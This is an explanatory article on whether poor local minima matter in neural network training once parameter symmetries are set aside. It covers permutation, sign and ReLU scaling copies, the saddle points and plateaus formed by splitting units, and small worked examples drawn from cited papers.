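# Do local optima matter in neural network training once parameter symmetry is ruled out?

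## What is a poor local minimum, and in what ways could it matter?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training a network means looking for weights that bring its outputs close to the desired ones on a set of examples. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, most of which lower the error a little. This procedure can stop at a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, even if some distant setting would do much better. Researchers have worried about this since the 1980s.

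Swapping two units inside a network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Any change of the weights that leaves the function the same is called a parameter symmetry. Because of these symmetries, a local minimum usually has many copies, all equally good. The copies increase the count of local minima without adding a new way for training to fail. The harder question is which local minima remain when all copies of a minimum are counted as one.

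### A network with four weights

Take a network with one input x, one output and a single hidden unit between them. It computes

f(x) = v · ReLU(wx + b) + c,

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The weights w and b decide where the hidden unit switches on and how steeply it rises, v scales its contribution, and c shifts the output up or down. (Strictly, b and c are biases, but training treats them like any other weight.) A wider network has more hidden units side by side and adds up their contributions. A deeper one feeds the outputs of one hidden layer into another. ReLU is one choice of activation function; smooth curves such as tanh and the sigmoid are others.

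The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used half the sum of the squared differences, and squared error is still common. Since the examples stay fixed during training, the loss depends only on the weights, and its graph over all possible weight settings is called the loss landscape. Gradient descent computes the slope of this landscape with respect to each weight w and changes w by −ε ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and ε, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a new small batch of examples at each step, which takes far less computation but adds noise. The lecture text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that this noise can help, because the local minima of one batch's loss need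 not be minima for the next batch, so the weights may leave a minimum when the batch changes.

Even the four-weight network can get stuck in a poor local minimum. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, trained it on five examples, with inputs 5, 4, 3, 1 and −1 and desired outputs 2, 1, 0, −3 and 3. At w = 1, b = −3, v = 1 and c = 0, the network fits the inputs 5, 4 and 3 exactly and outputs 0 on the other two, so the loss (the sum of squared errors) is 9 + 9 = 18. No small change to the weights can lower it. The hidden unit is off at x = 1 and x = −1 and stays off after a small change, so the output at both inputs is c. Those two inputs therefore contribute (c + 3)² + (c − 3)² = 18 + 2c² to the loss, which is at least 18. At w = −7, b = −4, v = 1 and c = 0, the network no longer fits the inputs 5 and 4, but it fits −1 exactly and the loss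 is only 14.

The setting with loss 18 is a poor local minimum because no small change improves it, though the same network could reach a clearly lower loss. Theorists call any local minimum that is not global "spurious", however small the difference in loss. This setting lies on a curve of equally bad ones, since doubling w and b while halving v leaves every output unchanged.

### Minima, saddle points and plateaus

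*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions for a general loss F. A global minimum is a weight setting θ where F is no higher than anywhere else. A local minimum is one where F is no higher than anywhere in some small neighbourhood of θ, and it is strict if F is higher everywhere else in that neighbourhood. A critical point is a setting where the gradient is zero. A saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum.

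The slope is zero at a critical point, so we look at the curvature to classify the point. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. For x² + y², the eigenvalues at the origin are 2 and 2, so the surface curves upwards in every direction and the origin is a minimum. For x² − y², they are 2 and −2, so the surface rises along x and falls along y, and the origin is a saddle point.

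The same saddle appears in the smallest network with two layers of weights. In Sun and colleagues' toy example, a network with weights v and w and no activation function must turn an input of 1 into an output of 1, so the loss is (vw − 1)² = 1 − 2vw + v²w². Near the origin the last term is negligible, and −2vw is x² − y² with the axes turned by 45 degrees, so the origin is a saddle point. The only minima are the settings with vw = 1, and all of them are global.

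A saddle point is strict if its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. If no eigenvalue is negative but some are zero, the Hessian does not determine what kind of critical point it is. For example, x² + y⁴ and x² − y⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, but the origin is a minimum of the first and a saddle point of the second. A saddle point like that of x² − y⁴ is degenerate. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) calls such points "bad" saddles and proves that they occur in deep networks without activation functions. Adding a third weight to the toy loss is enough to produce one. At the origin of (uvw − 1)², every second derivative is zero, but the loss falls if all three weights increase together.

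Gradient descent can take far longer to escape a degenerate saddle than a non-degenerate one. If it starts near the saddle of x² − y², at y = 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies y by 1.2, and y passes 1 after 38 steps. On x² − y⁴, whose saddle is degenerate, the same change in y takes about 1.25 million steps because the slope in y is much smaller near the origin.

Even at the strict saddle, escaping lowers the loss by less than 0.01 during the first 25 steps. A region like this, where the loss changes so slowly that training appears to have stopped, is called a plateau. It is hard to tell a plateau from a minimum by watching only the loss. In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) observed that when the loss stays constant for a long time, the weights may be stuck in a flat region, oscillating around a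 local minimum, or moving around a large obstacle.

The eigenvalues of the Hessian can show whether a critical point is a local minimum. Świrszcz and colleagues also built a ten-example classification problem for a network with two sigmoid hidden units and nine weights. At one critical point all nine eigenvalues are positive, from about 0.0008 to 6.4, which proves that it is a strict local minimum. Its loss is 0.578, but the network reaches 0.382 with other weights. From there the loss keeps falling as the weights grow towards infinity, so those weights are not a minimum of any kind. A poor local minimum therefore sometimes has to be defined by comparison with a loss the network can reach rather than with the global minimum.

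### Two meanings of "overparameterised"

People call a network overparameterised when it has more units or weights than it needs, but they measure this in two ways. One compares the network's size with the amount of training data. Soudry and Carmon (2016), in *No bad local minima*, give the example of AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million weights and 1.2 million training examples. The other compares the network's size with the complexity of the function it has to learn, which requires knowing how complex that function is.

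In the teacher-student setting, researchers can know the lowest possible loss. They fix the weights of one network, the teacher, and train a second network, the student, to reproduce its outputs. If the student has the same form as the teacher and at least as many hidden units, some setting of its weights copies the teacher perfectly. The lowest possible loss is then zero, so a run that settles above zero has failed to reach the minimum. With ordinary data, researchers usually don't know the lowest reachable loss, so a final loss of 0.3 might be a poor minimum or the best the network can do.

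Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, call a student overparameterised when it has more hidden units than its teacher, even by one. They note that practitioners usually mean that a network has more weights than training examples. The paper's students can never be overparameterised in that sense, because the paper averages the loss over all possible inputs, as if data were unlimited.

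### Why training ought to get stuck, and mostly did not

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is global. The loss of a neural network is not convex. For example, the toy loss (vw − 1)² is zero at v = w = 1 and at v = w = −1, but 1 halfway between them. Soudry and Carmon point out that without convexity, the general guarantees for SGD cover convergence to critical points and local minima but do not bound the loss there. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) remarks that classical numerical optimisation usually discourages gradient descent, partly because it easily gets stuck. The thesis *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) says that, a priori, one should expect a large network to have a great many saddle points and local optima, with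 no reason for the optima to be near the best.

Rumelhart and colleagues named local minima as the most obvious drawback of their method. In their experience, however, networks "very rarely" got stuck in poor minima, and only did so when they had just enough connections for the task. They argued that a few extra connections add dimensions to the space of weights, and that these dimensions provide paths around the barriers. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose book *Perceptrons* had set out the limits of earlier networks, were not persuaded. Sun and colleagues quote their complaint, from the book's expanded edition, that people "speak as though becoming trapped on local maxima were rarely a serious problem". Minsky and Papert wrote of maxima because they pictured learning as a climb. They conjectured that the problem would get worse as the number of input variables grew.

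Many practitioners long shared this fear. Goodfellow and colleagues recall that it motivated elaborate remedies such as unsupervised pretraining, which first trains the network on unlabelled data to find better starting weights. Then much larger networks, trained by SGD directly from random weights, reached negligible training error on complex tasks. The conjecture would suggest the opposite, and Soudry and Carmon still wrote in 2016 that the success of SGD had "long been a mystery".

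Sun and colleagues report that practitioners cannot train narrow networks well, and *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks* (2017) mentions important cases in which SGD gets stuck. But training usually succeeds, and symmetry was one candidate explanation. The statistician Cosma Shalizi wonders in a notebook page, *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), whether the landscape "isn't as bad as it first seems" because so much of it repeats.

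### Four ways to matter

The claim that local minima matter can mean at least four things. Training may end at a higher loss than the network could reach. It may reach a good loss but take far longer. It may succeed from some random starts and fail from others. Or every run may reach the same low loss but produce networks that compute different functions. Local minima may matter in some of these senses but not others, and a good deal of the apparent disagreement about them comes from failing to distinguish the senses.

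Sun and colleagues give a formula that separates the final loss from the time taken. Let ŵ be the weights at which training stopped, w^∞ the weights it would have approached if it had gone on forever, and F* the lowest possible loss. The shortfall F(ŵ) − F* is then

[F(ŵ) − F(w^∞)] + [F(w^∞) − F*].

More training shrinks the left bracket but not the right one, which is where poor local minima matter. Huang and colleagues found such minima in a teacher-student test with 17 hidden units in each network. They followed 10,000 random starts under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Many runs ended with losses above zero that longer training would not have removed. These losses clustered tightly around a few distinct values, each belonging to a family of local minima.

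Saddle points mostly affect how long training takes. Huang and colleagues state that the saddles in their model often slow training but leave the long-run loss unchanged. In practice, a long enough delay is as bad as getting stuck. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves, for its model, that every local minimum that is also a minimum-norm point is global and has zero loss. But moving a distance t from a saddle point along the escape route found in the proof lowers the loss only in proportion to t^N, where N is larger the more the network has to learn in one step. The surface x² − y⁴, with its million steps, has N = 4. A proof that there are no poor minima therefore does not show that training will finish in a reasonable time. It may not even show that training will end at a good solution. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*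 (2026) proves that all critical points outside a vanishingly small set are global minima, but adds that gradient descent may still approach the exceptions.

Whether a run succeeds depends on where it starts as well as on the landscape. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a case with a single ReLU unit in which an unlucky start leaves gradient descent permanently stuck at a non-global minimum. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) trained many students of the same teacher from different random starts and measured the fraction whose loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. The fraction fell as teachers gained hidden units, and it was usually highest for teachers whose units had very dissimilar weights. It also rose when the students' output weights learned faster, although this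 doesn't change the landscape. How much an unreliable method matters depends on how long each run takes. If one start in five succeeds, a success takes five attempts on average, which is practical for a toy network but impractical for a model that takes months to train.

Finally, minima with the same training loss can differ on new inputs. Suppose we train the four-weight network on only two examples, with an output of 0 at x = 0 and of 1 at x = 1. ReLU(x) and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) both fit these examples exactly, so the weights for each are a global minimum with zero training loss. At x = 2, however, the outputs are 2 and 1. The examples give no reason to prefer either function, but which one training finds matters to anyone who uses the network on new inputs. Copies that come from symmetry don't cause this problem because, as O'Reilly's *Beyond Gradient Descent* explains, they have the same error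 on the training data and behave identically on data the network has never seen.

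## How many local minima are copies created by permutation and sign symmetry?

In a network with one hidden layer of n tanh units, a typical local minimum is one of n! × 2ⁿ copies, because there are n! ways to order the units and 2ⁿ ways to choose which units have their signs flipped. With ten units, that is 3.7 billion weight settings that all compute the same function.

### How the copies arise

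A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = Aσ(Wx + b) + s.

Each row of W holds the incoming weights of one hidden unit, and the matching column of A holds its outgoing weights. The vector b contains the units' biases, s shifts the output, and σ applies the activation function to each unit separately. To reorder the units, multiply W and b by a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and multiply A by the transpose Pᵀ so that its columns follow. The output stays the same:

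APᵀσ(PWx + Pb) + s = APᵀPσ(Wx + b) + s = Aσ(Wx + b) + s.

The first step holds because σ applies the same function to each unit, so we can reorder the units before or after applying it. The second holds because PᵀP is the identity matrix. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman et al., 2024) gives the same derivation without biases and points out that any other matrix that can be applied before or after σ with the same result also produces a symmetry.

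Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), negating a tanh unit's incoming weights and bias negates its output. Negating its outgoing weights as well leaves its contribution to the next layer unchanged. Sigmoid units have nearly the same symmetry, but Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing* that the next layer's biases have to absorb an extra 1, since sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z).

ReLU has no sign symmetry, but it satisfies ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z) for every α > 0. We can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and divide its outgoing weights by α without changing the network's output. This is why the poor minimum of the four-weight network lies on a curve of equally bad settings. In a ReLU network with n hidden units, the copies of a minimum typically form n! separate n-dimensional surfaces, whereas in a tanh network they are isolated points.

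In a network without activation functions, we can multiply one layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the next layer's by its inverse without changing the output. In the toy loss (vw − 1)², we can multiply w by any nonzero number and divide v by it, so all the minima are copies of one another. They form the two branches of the curve vw = 1. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) generalise this in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* to a linear network with l square weight matrices and full-rank data. Its global minima form 2^(l−1) separate pieces, however wide the layers are.

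Larger architectures have the symmetries of their parts. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes these symmetries for the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Its attention layers contain several parallel components called heads, which we can reorder like hidden units. Each head also has a continuous symmetry, because it multiplies two weight matrices together and we can undo any invertible change to one by changing the other.

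### An example with eight copies

The function f(x) = tanh(x) − 2tanh(3x) needs two tanh units. The biases are zero, so we can write the weights as (1, 1; 3, −2), listing each unit's incoming weight and then its outgoing weight. Flipping the signs of both weights in one or both units gives three more settings, (−1, −1; 3, −2), (1, 1; −3, 2) and (−1, −1; −3, 2). Swapping the two units in all four settings gives another four, so there are 2! × 2² = 8 copies.

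The copies lie far apart, and the networks on the straight lines between them compute other functions. Halfway between (1, 1; 3, −2) and its swapped copy (3, −2; 1, 1), the weights are (2, −½; 2, −½), and the network computes −tanh(2x). At x = 0.5 its output is −0.76, while both copies give −1.35. Halfway between (1, 1; 3, −2) and its sign-flipped copy (−1, −1; −3, 2), all weights are zero and so is the output. If the training examples come from f, the loss is zero at all eight copies but positive at these midpoints. The loss along each line therefore has two minima with a barrier between them, although the networks at both ends compute the same function.

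All eight settings are at the same distance from the origin, √15, because reordering weights and flipping their signs never changes the sum of their squares. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, prove in general that the copies of an optimum lie on one sphere. Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises the sum of the squared weights, therefore adds the same penalty to each copy. The penalty does differ between the scaled copies of a ReLU network, whose weights can have very different sizes.

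The number of copies grows extremely fast with width. One layer of 512 tanh units, a modest width by current standards, gives about 4.7 × 10¹³²⁰. The counts multiply across hidden layers, so two such layers give about 2 × 10²⁶⁴¹.

### Are there any other symmetries?

In 1990 Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked whether reordering and sign flips are the only symmetries. If there were others, setting these copies aside would still leave duplicates among the remaining minima. Héctor Sussmann settled the question in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units and one output. The theorem concerns irreducible networks, those with no redundant units. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, state the conditions as follows:

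- No unit has incoming weights that are all zero, since its output would be constant.
- No unit has outgoing weights that are all zero, since it would contribute nothing.
- No two units have the same incoming weights and bias, even after a sign flip, since one unit could do the work of both.

If two irreducible networks compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden units, and reordering those units and flipping their signs turns one network into the other. An irreducible network with n hidden units therefore has exactly n! × 2ⁿ weight settings that compute its function, and no smaller network computes it.

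The theorem follows from a fact about tanh. If a set of units satisfies the first and third conditions, a weighted sum of their outputs plus a constant can be zero everywhere only if the constant and all the weights in the sum are zero. Now suppose two irreducible networks compute the same function. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of tanh units plus a constant that is zero everywhere. If a unit in one network had no counterpart in the other with the same incoming weights and bias up to sign, it would keep its nonzero outgoing weight in this sum, which is impossible. So every unit has such a counterpart, and their outgoing weights must match up to the same sign.

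Chen and colleagues instead asked which transformations of the whole weight space leave every network's function unchanged. According to the summary in Farrugia-Roberts (2023), *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, they found that reordering and sign flips generate all such transformations that are analytic (a strong form of smoothness) in tanh networks of any depth. Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, proved that, apart from some technical exceptions, the outputs of a deep tanh network determine its architecture and weights up to these symmetries. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) later established exactly when this holds.

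Redundant units create many more copies. The midpoint network (2, −½; 2, −½) has two identical units, so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, and every setting (2, a; 2, −1 − a) computes −tanh(2x). Farrugia-Roberts proves that all the copies of a reducible network are connected by paths along which the function never changes. An idle unit makes such paths possible. We can give it the incoming weights of a working unit, then gradually transfer the outgoing weight to it, which leaves the original unit idle. Repeating this reorders the units without changing the loss. If half of the available units are enough to compute the function, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two copies.

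Reducible settings take up no volume in weight space, so a random start almost never lands on one. Farrugia-Roberts warns that training could still favour them because they are simple solutions. For example, a student network with more units than its teacher can reach zero loss by leaving some units idle or duplicating others. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) treats the symmetries that come from extra units as separate classes, alongside reordering, scaling and sign flips.

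The theory for ReLU networks is less complete. A single unit computing ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x when a = b = 0 and also when a = 0 and b = −1, but rescaling cannot turn one setting into the other. Zhao, Walters and Yu report that in their experiments, hidden symmetries like this one became less likely as the input and layers grew wider, and more likely as the network grew deeper. Ignoring reordered and rescaled copies therefore removes most of the known duplication in a ReLU network, but may not remove all of it.

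### Symmetries that hold only on the data

Two networks can also give the same outputs on every training example but different outputs elsewhere. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) shows how to construct such pairs when a network has more hidden units than there are examples. With k examples, the method starts with k units whose outputs on those examples form an invertible matrix. After any change to the other units, solving a system of linear equations for the outgoing weights of these k units restores the original output on all k examples.

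Suppose the two-unit network tanh(x) − 2tanh(3x) has only one training input, x = 1. If we change the 3 to a 2, we can keep the output at x = 1 the same by lowering the first unit's outgoing weight from 1 to about 0.919. At x = 0.5, however, the new network, 0.919tanh(x) − 2tanh(2x), outputs −1.10, while the old one outputs −1.35.

The two networks are therefore not copies of each other, since parameter symmetry requires equal outputs for every input. The same paper trains neural networks to search for symmetries, including in pretrained transformers. The symmetries found may be only approximate, and the paper bounds how much they change the loss. An approximate symmetry can connect parameter settings with slightly different losses, so counting them as one point could hide a real difference between minima.

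### Why a copy cannot trap training

Suppose training has reached one of the eight copies in the example. Moving to another would gain nothing, since the loss there is the same. The copies also don't make the route to a minimum any harder. Let T be a reordering of the whole list of weights θ. Because the loss L is the same at θ and Tθ for every θ, the slopes at Tθ are the slopes at θ in the new order. A gradient step from Tθ therefore arrives at

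Tθ − εT∇L(θ) = T(θ − ε∇L(θ)),

which is the reordered version of the point that the step from θ reaches. The same holds for each later step, so the two runs compute the same function throughout training. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves this for SGD and notes that it extends to momentum, a common variant that averages past steps, and to small batches if both runs use the same ones. Sign flips work the same way.

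Multiplying one weight by a positive factor and dividing the other by the same factor preserves the loss but can change the path training takes. On the toy loss (vw − 1)², the starts v = w = 0.5 and v = 1, w = 0.25 both give an output of 0.25. After one gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1, the outputs are 0.331 and 0.415, so the second start has moved closer to the target of 1.

In the textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) draw the standard conclusion that these symmetries can give a network an enormous or even uncountable number of local minima, but that these minima all have the same cost and so are "not a problematic form of nonconvexity". They write that local minima could be a problem if their cost is high compared with that of the global minimum.

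Copies can make a good minimum easier to reach, but they usually raise the chance of reaching a poor one by the same factor, because a poor minimum usually has just as many copies. Random starts usually draw all the weights of a layer from the same distribution, so a start is as likely to be near one copy as another. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) uses this fact to add up the chances of starting near any copy of a solution. In *Symmetries of Neural Networks*, Shalizi takes from the early papers the observation that different starts lead to networks that behave almost the same. Copies explain how distant weight settings can behave alike, but not why training reaches copies of a good minimum more often than copies of a poor one.

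Glukhov (2024), in *Permutative redundancy and uncertainty of the objective in deep learning*, disagrees that the copies are harmless. With noisy gradients and a fixed learning rate, SGD keeps moving around near an optimum without settling on it. Glukhov argues that with so many equivalent optima, the landscape of a large network "likely becomes a tangled web of valleys and ridges". Any harm would have to come from the points between the copies, where the network computes a different function, such as −tanh(2x) in the example. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) does find obstacles there, in the form of saddle points on paths between equivalent minima. But training doesn't have to cross from one copy to another, and Glukhov's claim about large networks is a conjecture, as the word "likely" indicates.

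### What changes when copies count as one

Counting symmetric copies as one minimum reduces the number of minima but does not change the loss at any of them. The simplest example is the four-weight network, which has a poor local minimum with loss 18, while other weights reach 14. This minimum has no permutation or sign copies, because the network has only one hidden unit and ReLU has no sign symmetry. It does have rescaled copies, but counting them all as one still leaves a minimum with loss 18.

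Świrszcz and colleagues found a strict minimum in a network with two sigmoid units. All nine eigenvalues of its Hessian are positive, so no direction is flat and neither unit can be redundant. Permutation and sign symmetry therefore make it one of exactly eight equivalent minima. Each has a loss of 0.578, although the network can reach 0.382, so counting the eight as one still leaves a single poor minimum.

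Conversely, a loss can have many copies and no poor minima. In *Learning One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, Ge, Lee and Ma (2018) studied a teacher-student problem with normally distributed inputs. Under the usual squared error, SGD failed to find the teacher's weights even with fresh examples at every step, which suggested that it was getting stuck in poor minima. They then designed a different loss and proved that all its local minima are global when the teacher's units have perpendicular incoming weights. These minima are copies of one another. Each consists of the teacher's incoming weights in some order and with some choice of signs, up to a small error in length.

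To find out what remains without the copies, researchers treat copies as one point, align networks after training, or build networks without symmetry. The simplest way to do the first is to choose one representative from each set of copies. For a single tanh layer with one input, Farrugia-Roberts removes redundant units, flips signs until every incoming weight is positive, and then sorts the units by incoming weight, largest first. All eight settings in the example become (3, −2; 1, 1). If the incoming weights are w₁ and w₂, such representatives fill the region w₁ > w₂ > 0, one eighth of the weight space. Chen and colleagues derived similar wedge- and cone-shaped regions for tanh networks in general.

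Searching only one such region would still cover every function the network can compute. Reed and Marks mention an experiment in which this restriction roughly halved the search time of simulated annealing, a method that makes random jumps, on a tiny logic problem. They see no good reason to impose it on gradient descent, because the regions are identical and a hard boundary could create new poor minima along it. Gradient descent can leave its starting region, although Reed and Marks state that it naturally stays there. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with target output tanh(x) − 2tanh(3x), the loss is half the squared error, and training starts at (1.1, 1; 1, −2). With a learning rate of 0.2, the first step moves w₁ from 1.1 to 1.06 and w₂ from 1 to 1.08, which reverses their order and puts the weights in the neighbouring region. This does no harm, because the loss there is an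 exact copy of the loss in the first region.

Researchers can align two separately trained networks by reordering the units of one to match the other as closely as possible, then measure whether a loss barrier remains between them. In the example, this would turn (3, −2; 1, 1) back into (1, 1; 3, −2) and remove the barrier. Lim and colleagues instead remove the symmetry from the architecture before training. They either fix some weights at constant values or use an activation function that mixes the units, so that reordering the units changes the output.

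## How does symmetry create saddle points and plateaus?

Two hidden units with the same incoming weights are equivalent to a single unit. The critical points of a narrower network therefore reappear in a wider one, where each becomes a line or larger region of constant loss.

### Splitting one unit in two

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They start from a critical point of the smaller network and replace one hidden unit, which has incoming weights w (including the bias) and a nonzero outgoing weight v, with two units. Both new units have incoming weights w, and their outgoing weights are αv and (1 − α)v, where α can be any real number, even a negative one. The outgoing weights still add up to v, so the network's output stays the same for every input.

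The new point is also critical. Let r(x) be the slope of the loss on example x with respect to the network's output; for half the squared error, this is the output minus the target. In the smaller network, the slopes of the loss with respect to v and w are

Σ r(x)σ(w·x) and v Σ r(x)σ′(w·x)x,

where the sums run over the training examples. Both slopes are zero at a critical point, and since v is not zero, the second sum must be. In the wider network r(x) is the same, so the slopes for each twin contain the same two sums, with αv or (1 − α)v in place of v. They are zero for every α, which gives a whole line of critical points.

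To see which of them are saddle points, suppose the original point is a minimum at which all eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive. Now move the twins apart, shifting the incoming weights of the first by (1 − α)u and those of the second by −αu, where u is a small vector. To first order, the two changes in the output cancel. To second order, the loss changes by

½ α(1 − α) uᵀAu, with A = v Σ r(x)σ″(w·x)xxᵀ.

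The sign of this expression decides between three cases:

- If uᵀAu is positive for every nonzero u, the points with α between 0 and 1 are local minima and all others are saddle points.
- If uᵀAu is negative for every nonzero u, the points with α below 0 or above 1 are local minima and all others are saddle points.
- If uᵀAu is positive for some u and negative for others, every point on the line is a saddle point.

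The expression covers only one way of moving the weights, but Fukumizu and Amari prove that no other small change lowers the loss at the points listed as minima. At α = 0 and α = 1, one of the twin units has an outgoing weight of zero, so its incoming weights can change without affecting the loss. After such a change, giving that unit a small outgoing weight of the right sign lowers the loss.

For example, suppose a network with one tanh unit and no biases is trained to output 0.65, 1.36 and 0.70 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Its loss, half the sum of squared errors, has a minimum of 0.1282 almost exactly at w = v = 1, where A is about 0.09. In the notation used for the eight copies, (1, ½; 1, ½) and (1, 2; 1, −1) are two ways to split the unit, and both still compute tanh(x). Changing the incoming weights of the first to 1.1 and 0.9 raises the loss to 0.1286, while changing those of the second to 0.9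 and 0.8 lowers it to 0.1268. The first split is a local minimum and the second is a saddle point, although both lie on the same line.

Every local minimum on such a line is spurious, because the line also contains saddle points with the same loss, and some points near those saddles have lower loss. Fukumizu and Amari presented this as the first formal proof that such networks can have poor local minima. Earlier researchers thought they had found some in networks trained on the XOR function, but later proofs showed that those minima existed only at infinite weights.

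The same line also explains plateaus. When training uses one example at a time, the weights move towards the stretch of minima and fluctuate randomly along it until they reach the stretch of saddle points and escape. The loss curve therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

### More than two twins

*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) extends the classification to a unit split into any number of parts, for smooth activation functions and squared error. Ding and colleagues call A the unit's inner Hessian. If uᵀAu is always positive, the local minima are exactly the splits in which every part has a positive share. If it is always negative, they are exactly the splits with one positive share and all others negative. Shares of 0.6, 0.6 and −0.2 fit neither pattern, and Ding and colleagues prove that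 they give a saddle point whenever A is not entirely zero.

Splitting a unit at a minimum gives a plateau made up entirely of minima only in degenerate cases, such as a unit whose output on the training examples doesn't respond to small changes in its incoming weights. Widening a network therefore turns nearly every poor minimum into a plateau that includes saddle points from which the loss can decrease, though training may still get stuck on part of the plateau. Splitting a unit at a saddle point always gives saddle points.

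### The pass between two copies

Networks with identical units also lie between copies of a minimum. The straight line from (1, 1; 3, −2) to its swapped copy passes through one, but other networks with identical units usually have lower loss. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* constructs a better path. It brings the incoming weights of two units together in small steps, minimising the loss over all the other weights after each step. Once the incoming weights coincide, it shifts the outgoing weights until they are equal too. At this "permutation point", swapping the units leaves the weights unchanged, so following the same path backwards with the two units swapped leads to the other copy.

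A permutation point is one of Fukumizu and Amari's critical points, because the loss there is a local minimum for a network with one unit fewer. In a deep network, however, a unit has an outgoing weight to every unit in the next layer. Two units at a permutation point have the same incoming weights, so we can shift each outgoing weight from one to the other without changing the output. The loss is therefore constant in at least as many directions as the next layer has units.

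The paper also concludes that every point in this flat region is a critical point. That is true for networks with one output, but not in general for networks with several. With several outputs, the slope with respect to a unit's incoming weights is a sum of contributions, one for each outgoing weight, and at a critical point only the total has to be zero. If the twins split some outgoing weights in one proportion and the rest in another, the contributions may no longer cancel. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) therefore counts only splits that use the same proportions for all of a unit's outgoing weights. With two twins, these splits form a line.

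The slope that appears off this line helps training. Shifting the weights doesn't change the loss, so even an arbitrarily small shift followed by a much smaller step downhill lowers it. A split unit with several outgoing weights is therefore at a saddle point for every α unless each contribution is zero on its own. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018) found this extra condition in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, which extended Fukumizu and Amari's construction to deep networks. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) describes the condition as extremely unlikely to hold in practice.

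An experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, suggests that the loss barrier between permuted copies of a network is lower in wider networks. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* used networks with two hidden layers of 10, 15, 20 or 25 units each and merged two similar units in the second layer. In most cases the loss rose all the way to the permutation point, where the two units merge, so that point is a saddle point and not a minimum. In a few cases the path crossed a saddle point earlier. The loss rose less in wider networks, and accuracy on the training images fell only slightly.

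### Counting saddles and global minima

Suppose a network needs at least r* hidden units to reach zero loss, and its solution with exactly r* units is unique up to reordering the units. This network has r*! isolated global minima, one for each ordering. Şimşek and colleagues prove that adding one unit joins them all into a single connected set, because the spare unit makes it possible to reorder the others without changing the loss. In a deep network, one extra unit per hidden layer is enough.

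This connected set is made up of flat pieces, such as lines and planes. With r* = 2 and three hidden units there are 12 pieces. In six of them two units share a role, and in the other six one unit has an outgoing weight of zero. The critical points of narrower networks also become flat pieces, and their number is easy to work out. If a critical point has r different units and the wide network has m, each of the m units must take one of the r roles, and no role may stay empty. The number of ways to do this is

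G(r, m) = Σ (−1)^(r−i) C(r, i) i^m,

where i runs from 1 to r and C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the r roles.

Just above the minimal width r*, the critical pieces outnumber the global ones. If r* = 30 and the network has 31 units, each minimum of the 29-unit network gives 6.6 times as many critical pieces as there are global ones, and each minimum of the 28-unit network gives about 30 times as many. As width grows further, the global pieces come to outnumber the critical ones. If the narrower networks don't have too many distinct critical points, the ratio of critical to global pieces at width m is at most ((r* − 1)/r*)^m, which is about 2.4 in a million for r* = 4 and m = 45. Adding layers strengthens both effects.

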